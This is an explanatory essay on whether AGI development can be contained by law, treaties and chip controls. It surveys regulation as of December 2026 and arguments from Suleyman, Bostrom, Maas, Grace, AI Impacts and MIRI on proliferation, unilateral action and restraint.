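# Why powerful technologies are hard to contain, and whether AGI could be built outside any regulation

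## What containment means and where AGI could be built outside the rules

Containing a technology means keeping its development, acquisition and use within limits that a society has set. Governments have tried to contain weapons, industrial chemicals and trade secrets. Some of those efforts lasted for decades, and others failed within a few years. The same problem now arises with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, and with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work. Some researchers and politicians want laws or treaties to slow or stop the building of these systems until developers know how to keep them safe. A common objection is that a rival state, a lightly regulated company or a malicious group would build AGI anyway.

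Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, did much to popularize the word "containment" in AI. Suleyman (2023), in *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, defines it as the power to restrain a technology, and to shut it down where necessary, at any point from early research to everyday use. He argues that containment is needed because inventors lose control of their inventions early. Thomas Edison, for example, meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Taken strictly, Suleyman's definition is hard to meet, because few societies could shut down a mature technology at will. In a broader sense, containment can be partial or temporary.

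### Four forms of containment

The most ambitious form of containment is to prevent the invention, which fails the first time anyone succeeds in making it. In 2024 a group of biologists writing in *Science* urged their field not to create "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

Limits on acquisition try to keep an existing technology in few hands, as nuclear non-proliferation does. Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors, weakens these limits with each new owner, so they can remain partly effective for a long time. Limits on use leave the technology widely available but forbid certain applications. They suit dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and harmful or military uses. For example, towns need chlorine to clean their water, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using it as a weapon.

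Delaying AGI changes only when it arrives, so the value of delay depends on what people do with the extra years. A law that everyone expects to collapse after a decade may still be worth passing if people use the decade to build defences. People who disagree about whether AGI "can be contained" often have different forms of containment in mind. For example, the claim that AGI will arrive eventually is an objection to permanent prevention but not, by itself, to delay.

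Every form of containment needs a regime, meaning the laws, treaties, inspections and penalties that together limit the technology. International regimes also need verification, which is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. An outside project is an effort to build AGI that no regime controls, because it is secret or exempt, because its host state does not take part, or because the people running it ignore the law.

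### What it takes to build advanced AI

Today's advanced AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. To make one, a developer needs specialised chips, electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people.

The chips supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,000 chip-years, or three months on some 32,000 H100s. With cooling and supporting equipment, the chips would draw around 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert a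 mixed stock of hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance.

Because large training runs need so much hardware, several laws and bills set a compute threshold, a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a developer must report a run, accept monitoring or not carry it out. Chip production also has chokepoints, stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls those stages can control who gets chips. For example, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

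The other inputs are harder to control. Much training data comes from the public internet, and algorithms spread through published papers and people who change jobs. Algorithmic progress also lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time. Skilled people are scarce, but this may limit development less than it used to. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe researchers who increasingly find that their own models help them build better ones, faster and faster.

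Training a model and running it require very different amounts of compute. In training, the developer passes large amounts of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. As a rule of thumb, this takes six FLOP per weight for every token, or word fragment, of training data. Running the finished model takes about two FLOP per weight for every token it processes. A model with a trillion weights, all of them active, therefore uses 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would be enough to generate about fifty trillion tokens of output.

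Training produces a file of weights. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive from an ordinary electronics shop and in the memory of sixteen H100s. Anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training, whereas a state that steals a nuclear bomb design must still enrich the uranium. But sixteen chips run only one copy at a modest pace, so an organisation that wants thousands of copies doing research around the clock still needs a data centre.

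A model's weights can spread through theft or deliberate release. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights and cannot recall them afterwards. A rival without the weights can still acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs.

### Five kinds of outside project

The phrase "someone will build it anyway" covers projects that have little in common beyond their escape from the rules.

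One way AGI could be built outside the rules is through an open programme in a state that rejects them. Such a state breaks no promise and has no need to hide, so it can spend public money, build power stations and recruit freely. Inspectors have no right of entry, so other governments can respond only with export controls, sanctions, threats or an offer good enough to persuade the state to join.

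A secret programme in a state that has accepted the regime faces nearly the opposite situation. Verification exists mainly to detect such programmes. The state can use government resources but must hide them, which is expensive and slows the work. It also risks losing the benefits of membership.

Military and intelligence programmes can lawfully operate outside a regulatory regime, because legislators often exempt them. The host government knows about such a project and may be its only customer. Other countries may suspect the project exists but be unable to point to any violation, and the domestic regulator, which might understand the risks best, has no authority over it.

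A company can legally avoid strict rules by operating from a country with few of them, much as shipowners register vessels under flags of convenience. Such a company depends more on foreign suppliers, investors and customers than a large state does, so regulators in other countries can still put pressure on it if they choose to act.

Criminal and extremist groups ignore the law wherever they are. They have the least money and the fewest specialists, and they would struggle to assemble 32,000 advanced chips unnoticed. They are more likely to download, steal or adapt a model that somebody else has trained, so securing model weights matters more for containing them than setting a threshold on training.

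Which controls would work depends on who is trying to build AGI. Restricting chip sales might stop a company but do little against a government with its own chip industry. A treaty could bind a cautious state but would not restrain a terrorist cell.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the Trump administration shifted from its predecessor's focus on AI risk to winning a race against China, and began removing regulation it saw as burdensome. The states kept legislating. In 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious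 safety incidents. New York has a comparable law, the RAISE Act. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

At the federal level, voluntary arrangements have filled some of the gap. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

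US practice may already be stricter than the written law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed system of compulsory approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration does now. If they are right, American companies already face something close to a licensing requirement, but it depends on the current administration rather than on law.

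Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 4 December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues note that none would override stronger state laws.

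The proposals differ on points that matter for projects outside the rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A licence that applies only at release could miss a company that keeps its strongest system for its own use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other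 provisions would take 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its definitions also limit whom it covers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the July version, which Trahan has since revised, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later substantial modifications, and a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that had trained or begun training one. An efficient model trained below that threshold would not be covered, and a government laboratory might not be either. An earlier bipartisan draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, left a wider gap because it covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, which would have excluded a well-funded start-up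 with no sales. The state laws apply a revenue condition only to their "large" category, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, is the most developed statute. It places duties on providers of general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the providers of such models have further duties on testing, incident reporting and security. The Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether public bodies or private firms operate them. A European laboratory working only for a defence ministry could therefore build very capable systems outside the Act.

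China regulates AI through narrower rules. Measures that took effect in 2023 govern generative AI services for the Chinese public and require security assessments of services that could sway public opinion. They exempt organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public, so they don't cover a purely internal project. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that the country still had no unified national AI law. The day before, China's planning agency had said that work on comprehensive legislation would speed up.

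No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system a country may build. The nearest thing to one is a convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and says it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, to enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. Even in force, the convention would not cover national defence.

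No such treaty exists, so a secret programme in a member state is hypothetical for now, and every national AI programme looks like the open kind. The dispute over projects outside the rules is therefore mostly about regimes that have not been created yet.

### The argument in five premises

The case that rules on AGI would fail to prevent a catastrophe rests on five premises:

1. AGI is attractive to build.
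2. Some capable actors will stay outside any regime.
3. Those actors can obtain the inputs.
4. Nobody will stop them in time.
5. One such project is enough to cause catastrophe.

The first four claims together imply an AGI that no regime governs, and the fifth implies that it leads to disaster. The argument needs all five, so a critic has to refute only one. Even if each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three.

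Defenders answer that the middle premises need only one success among many attempts. Suppose ten actors each have a 5 per cent chance of evading the rules over some period. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. But the chances are probably not independent, because all ten actors may need chips from the same few suppliers, and an inspection method that catches one may well catch the others. How correlated their chances are matters about as much as how capable each actor is.

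Recent politics gives the first two premises some support. When leaders of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering and President Trump showed no interest, as Leicht and Singer recount. Singer adds that Beijing's refusal probably reflects current geopolitics and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The call for restraint also came from the people best placed to profit from going faster, so the builders of an attractive technology do not always want to develop it at full speed.

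In the fourth premise, "in time" can mean before the project finishes or before everyone else has defences against what it makes. A regime might miss the first deadline but still meet the second. Verification affects whether a regime can meet either one, and Singer calls the science of verification nascent.

On the fifth premise, Leicht warns that if even one major developer abandons an industry consensus to slow down, "we still face almost as much risk." The warning is about a company already at the frontier, so it applies more readily to a large state programme than to a small group running last year's model, which might face stronger systems controlled by others. The damage an outside project could do depends partly on how far it is behind the leaders when it succeeds.

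## The argument that powerful technologies spread despite controls

The belief that somebody will build AGI regardless of the law rests partly on history and partly on probability. Mustafa Suleyman has made the best-known historical case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has supplied much of the theory, including a conjecture about which capabilities people eventually acquire. He and two colleagues also modeled what happens when many actors can each go ahead alone. Neither Suleyman nor Bostrom concludes that societies should give up on control.

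### Suleyman's containment problem

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that nearly every foundational technology since fire and stone tools has become cheaper and easier to use, and then spread. Inventors, academics, companies and political leaders compete for their own reasons, and nobody directs the process. As a result, technologies tend to spread widely, with consequences that nobody can fully predict or control, which Suleyman calls the containment problem. He expects the same of AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of living organisms), the "coming wave" of the title.

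Lower prices matter because they let more people use a technology. Suleyman describes a seminar shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic at which a professor showed how fast the price of DNA synthesisers was falling. The machines cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fitted on a bench in a garage, and anyone with graduate-level training in biology could use one. The professor concluded that a single person probably had the capacity to kill a billion people. Whether or not that figure was right, inspectors who can monitor a few dozen government laboratories could not check every garage that might hold a synthesiser.

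Suleyman thinks four features make the new technologies harder to contain than earlier ones. They have asymmetric effects, so a small group can do damage out of proportion to its size, as a swarm of drones might to a conventional army. They improve very quickly, which he calls hyper-evolution, because development increasingly happens in software instead of physical materials. They are "omni-use", meaning that they have many purposes, as a computer does and a nuclear weapon doesn't, so banning one would also take away its benefits. And they are increasingly autonomous, which gives people fewer chances to intervene. For AGI, asymmetry and autonomy mostly increase the harm that one project outside regulation could do, while rapid improvement and wide usefulness make it harder to prevent such a project from starting.

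Suleyman also lists the incentives to build: competition between states, enormous financial rewards, and an open research culture spread across many countries. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2023) argues that regulation is essential but cannot remove these incentives. He says every government wants both to control AI and to lead in it, and that "advantage and control point in opposing directions." His example is China, which regulates civilian AI strictly but, he says, places no meaningful barriers on military work. His evidence for the military claim is what Western defence and policy insiders told him, and they have their own reasons to believe it.

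Suleyman thinks a moratorium is unlikely for the same reasons. He also thinks a lasting one would be dangerous, because societies that stop innovating tend to lose the capacity to solve their problems. Enforcing strict limits might also take mass surveillance. He therefore sees a dilemma in which openness risks catastrophe and control risks dystopia. He ends the book's first chapter by saying that containment is not, on the face of it, possible, and yet must be. His doubt that it is possible is a forecast based on present incentives, but his claim that it must be possible is about the stakes and is not evidence that containment is feasible.

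The book ends with ten steps towards containment, from technical safety research and audits to export controls, treaties and a popular movement. Suleyman thinks governments can slow the wave for some time and in some areas, and that the concentrated supply of chips helps in the near term. But he doubts that anyone can keep the technology in a few hands for good. He founded two AI companies and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that nobody can stop AI, although he uses it to argue for more control.

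Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, find much of the pessimistic case compelling but say that professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic. The metaphor implies that a technology spreads whatever anyone decides, but the choices of companies, buyers and regulators affect how far it goes. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread around the world, according to Brad Worley's review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. But a technology earns the label "general-purpose" largely by spreading into many uses, so a list of them will contain few that societies held back. A fairer test would start with the technologies that somebody seriously tried to restrict and count how many spread anyway.

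Worley thinks the book overstates the threat and neglects the chance that societies will adapt step by step, and he calls most of its ten steps grandiose and largely unattainable. A failure of control matters less if the threat is smaller, but if the steps are unattainable, Suleyman is right that containment looks impossible. Mitcham and Fuchs make a similar complaint about Suleyman's call for an Apollo programme on AI safety. They say that putting a man on the moon was a hard engineering problem, while an international safety programme would be more like trying to end poverty. They doubt that any existing state or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development everywhere.

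In their review of Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) agree that powerful technologies are hard to contain but reject part of his remedy. Suleyman wants to strengthen the nation-state, but they point out that rivalry between nation-states is a large part of what makes containment hard. No state can contain these technologies alone, so they argue that containment has to be international and that states would have to give up some sovereignty to achieve it. They add that states could choose to cooperate, which is a more hopeful reading of the incentives than Suleyman's.

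### The technological completion conjecture

Suleyman generalises from past inventions, while Bostrom starts from what is physically possible. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*.

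According to this argument, even if funders neglect a line of research or governments discourage it, instruments and understanding keep improving as long as science in general continues. Eventually somebody reaches the same capability by an indirect route, or the original route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, any fixed compute threshold gradually weakens.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people never achieve it, however hard they try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research elsewhere continues. A successful permanent ban on AGI would be the second kind of case, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming the conclusion.

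Even if the conjecture is true, "eventually" could mean ten years or a thousand, so it doesn't show how long a delay can last. Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability doesn't determine how, or whether, people will use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in force at the time.

Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that even if people are bound to develop every technology they can, it helps if protective technologies come before the dangerous ones, or soon after. He recommends slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he suggests discouraging research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for an easier path to the bomb. If nobody can prevent a harmful technology forever,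 he thinks a short delay can still help.

### The unilateralist's curse

How soon somebody builds a dangerous technology depends partly on how many actors are able to. Suppose that *n* actors could each build it, and that each independently does so with probability *p*. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 per cent, this gives about 23 per cent for five actors, the earlier figure of about 40 per cent for ten, and about 64 per cent for twenty, even though each actor is 95 per cent likely to hold back. For AGI, *p* has to include the ability to succeed as well as the willingness to try. A criminal group that would gladly build AGI but cannot get the chips adds almost nothing to the chance that somebody builds it.

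Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that an actor can launch a harmful initiative without being greedy or malicious. In their model, every actor cares only about the common good and wants to launch an initiative only if its true value to everyone, *V*, is positive. Nobody knows *V*, so each actor estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimate equals *V* plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. When *V* is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead if the error is larger than −*V*. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, the probability that a given actor wrongly goes ahead is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).

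Suppose that *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then makes the mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes it is about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with twenty. The most optimistic actor decides the outcome, and the highest estimate tends to rise as the group grows, even though the average estimate becomes more accurate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth does it anyway. Similarly, if AI developers disagree about the dangers of AGI, those who worry least are the most likely to build it first.

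These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each actor's chance of success is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that controls on AI chips collapse. If they collapse, each of twenty actors has an even chance of building AGI, and if they hold, nobody can. Any single actor's chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10 per cent instead of 64 per cent, and adding a hundred more actors would not raise it above 10 per cent. The drawback is that if the controls collapse, about ten of the twenty actors succeed on average.

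The model also assumes that actors cannot stop one another. If other states stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the figure for twenty independent actors would fall from 64 per cent to about 40. If they stopped nine in ten, it would fall below 10 per cent. Enforcement can therefore change the outcome even when it is well short of perfect, although it needs to be very good when there are many capable actors.

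Vetoes create the reverse problem, in which too few good initiatives go ahead because any one member of a group can block them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. If twenty states were each 95 per cent likely to ratify, independently, the chance of all twenty doing so would be only about 36 per cent. An AGI treaty could avoid this by taking effect without unanimous ratification, but that would leave some states outside the regime.

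The formula also needs a time period. If five actors each have a 5 per cent chance of success every year, the average wait for the first success is a little over four years. If a regime cuts each actor's chance to 1 per cent a year, the average wait is about twenty years. Somebody almost certainly succeeds eventually in both cases, so the long-run probability does not show this delay. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but Suleyman's claim about falling prices is a reason to expect it to rise.

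Well-meaning actors who understand the curse can correct for it by sharing evidence, holding a vote, or asking how far to trust their own estimate if everyone else has judged against going ahead. In an example where true values and errors both follow a standard bell curve, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that someone alone could act on any estimate above zero, but each member of a pair should act only on estimates above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only on estimates above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a similar correction, in which actors take into account that others have held back. Deferring to national law helps within a country but recreates the problem between countries, because the country with the highest opinion of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Actors who don't care about the common good have no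 reason to use any of these remedies.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that if everyone in history had deferred to the group, the world might have lost much of the progress that began with dissidents and mavericks. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession as evidence against their advice to defer. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have been useful mainly because people used to be too deferential. The historical objection is also weaker for AGI than for most inventions, because even if acting alone has mostly had good results, a single bad one could be irreversible.

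### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considers whether a single result could be that bad. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and notes that people cannot un-invent things.

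His main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined history, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. The physicist who discovered this could not warn colleagues without spreading the secret, and others would soon work it out for themselves. Governments could not remove glass, metal and electricity from the world, so sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, and others would follow.

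The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their territory closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something highly illegal.
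- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

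Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability according to who causes the damage and why.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Thought experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people with extreme motives are enough | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first survives largely unharmed |
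| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead because they misjudge it | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter |

AGI could fit more than one of these types. A downloadable model that helped anyone make a pandemic virus would be a Type 1 vulnerability. A race between states or companies looks more like Type 2a. In a similar case, Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. Competition would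 have led them to put the whole world at risk even though nobody wanted a disaster.

The original urn metaphor has a weakness as a guide to policy, because a hand that draws blindly cannot avoid the black balls. Bostrom accepts this and suggests adding textures to the balls, so that people get some clue to the colour before they draw, and replacing the single hand with a crowd of prospectors. The metaphor then allows for choosing what to research, but also for rivals who choose differently.

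Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, though he supports giving up particular dangerous lines of work. Changing people's motives would do little against Type 1. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would cut the Type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a new technology would require. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number of would-be destroyers covers only about 0.3 of one order, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the range.

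That leaves much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them. As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output in total. He says almost nothing about its dangers but warns readers not to infer that they are small. The system is very close to the surveillance state that Suleyman fears. It also wouldn't stop a government that wanted to build the technology itself, so Bostrom thinks global governance is necessary too.

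Less drastic controls can work when a technology needs something scarce. Bostrom calls restricting access to materials and equipment a great way to reduce some threats, but useless when the ingredients are everywhere. Training AGI requires scarce chips, which makes it more like building a real atomic bomb than the hypothetical one made from glass and a battery. The comparison is weaker, though, because trained weights can be copied and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

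## The argument that restraint works and AI can be limited through its chips

Several researchers have begun to collect examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, which are missing from Suleyman's list. They think societies hold back from useful technologies more often than claims of inevitability suggest. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. A team there has drafted an international agreement to prevent it, mainly by controlling chips.

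### Technologies that people held back from

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that governments and companies have dropped many technologies that people at the time thought inevitable. He says he has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more analysis.

Some of these examples are only delays. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A profitable invention can evidently be delayed for a long time, but nobody was trying to contain the flying shuttle. Projects that governments considered or started and then abandoned are closer to what a ban on AGI would require. Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological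 "death dust", weather control, a ten-gigaton bomb, an early Soviet internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began.

Maas finds a mixture of reasons for restraint. Some projects looked too expensive or unlikely to work, while bureaucratic rivalry, political instability or diplomatic bargaining ended others. In a few cases officials seem to have worried about the risks, their treaty commitments, their country's reputation or public opinion. Maas thinks this variety gives lawyers options beyond a global treaty. For example, early funding and hardware favoured symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and this may have delayed neural networks by decades. Governments might therefore slow a line of research by steering money towards different hardware.

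Maas also thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember new weapons and broken treaties better than cancelled projects, and later observers tend to assume that a cancelled project would never have worked. But because Maas searched specifically for restraint, his 160 cases cannot show how often attempts at it succeed. He also does not claim that they make a ban on AGI likely. Giving up a technology was easier when the payoff was distant and uncertain, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. In the Verfassungsblog essay, he says that AI has these features weakly or not at all, and he treats restraint as a backup strategy.

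Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is more optimistic, because she thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Her examples of valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed include nuclear energy, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning. Other technologies are delayed even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

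Grace says that countries with very different cultures have often become cautious about the same things without signing an agreement. Almost no country pursues human cloning, for instance. Shared information, professional norms and similar local laws can produce this caution, so she thinks it is a mistake to picture coordination only as a world government or a perfect treaty. She also criticises the habit of treating any weakness in a policy as total failure, such as dismissing a rule because it missed one project or a delay because it would be temporary.

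Grace also disputes the idea that AI development must be an arms race. In a simple arms race, two players each choose whether to build. A player loses one unit by building but takes ten from the other by building alone, so each does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Grace adds a chance, *p*, that any building destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units. Building alone is then worth 9 − 20*p*, so it is better than both holding back only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other player is already building, joining in is better as long as *p* is below 90 per cent. When *p* is between 45 and 90 per cent, each player does better by copying the other, and both could settle on holding back if each trusted the other to do the same.

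Grace works through the case of 50 per cent and stresses that the payoffs are invented. The result depends a good deal on them. If extinction meant a loss of 100 units instead of ten, building alone would stop being worthwhile once *p* passed about 8 per cent. But the players act on the risk they believe in, so a government that thinks the danger is tiny is still in an ordinary arms race.

### Preventing an invention and preventing its spread

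AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, collects what it calls resisted technological temptations. These are cases in which people had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harms that would not soon fall on them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group had investigated by October 2023, with rough estimates of what restraint cost:

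- Geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even the experiments that would have to come first.
- Nuclear power could have brought some countries $1 billion to $10 billion a year and saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened them.
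- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ethics boards rarely approve them.

If these estimates are roughly right, societies can turn down enormous benefits for decades. This can be unwise, since the restraint on vaccine trials may have caused a great many deaths.

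AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* also argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation, a claim that matters more for AGI. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which need educated people, capital, the rule of law and some prospect of profit. If regulation destroys one of these clusters, the work usually does not move to another country. Once a technology exists, however, imitators have designs to copy, can hire people with the right skills, and know that the effort will be profitable. Nuclear power is again the main example. American regulation made new reactors uneconomic, and even the countries that still build them use designs from before 1970.

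By this argument, AGI should be stopped before anybody builds it. That is difficult because the United States and China both already have strong clusters in advanced AI, so eliminating one would leave the other. AI Impacts concedes that AI researchers can work remotely and that a finished system is easy to transmit. But it argues that some stages of the chip supply chain have only one or a few leading companies, and that algorithmic progress would slow during a long pause as money and talent moved to other industries. Most of its precedents for restraint lasted about 50 years, but whether they apply to AI depends on why they lasted.

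### An agreement led by the United States and China

Maas, Grace and AI Impacts argue that restraint is possible but don't specify a regime. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft one, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed version so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team. They want to halt progress before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research, and to maintain the halt until superintelligence can be built safely, which could take decades.

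They think the agreement has to cover the whole world. In 2025 they estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They argue that a coalition led by the two countries could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join.

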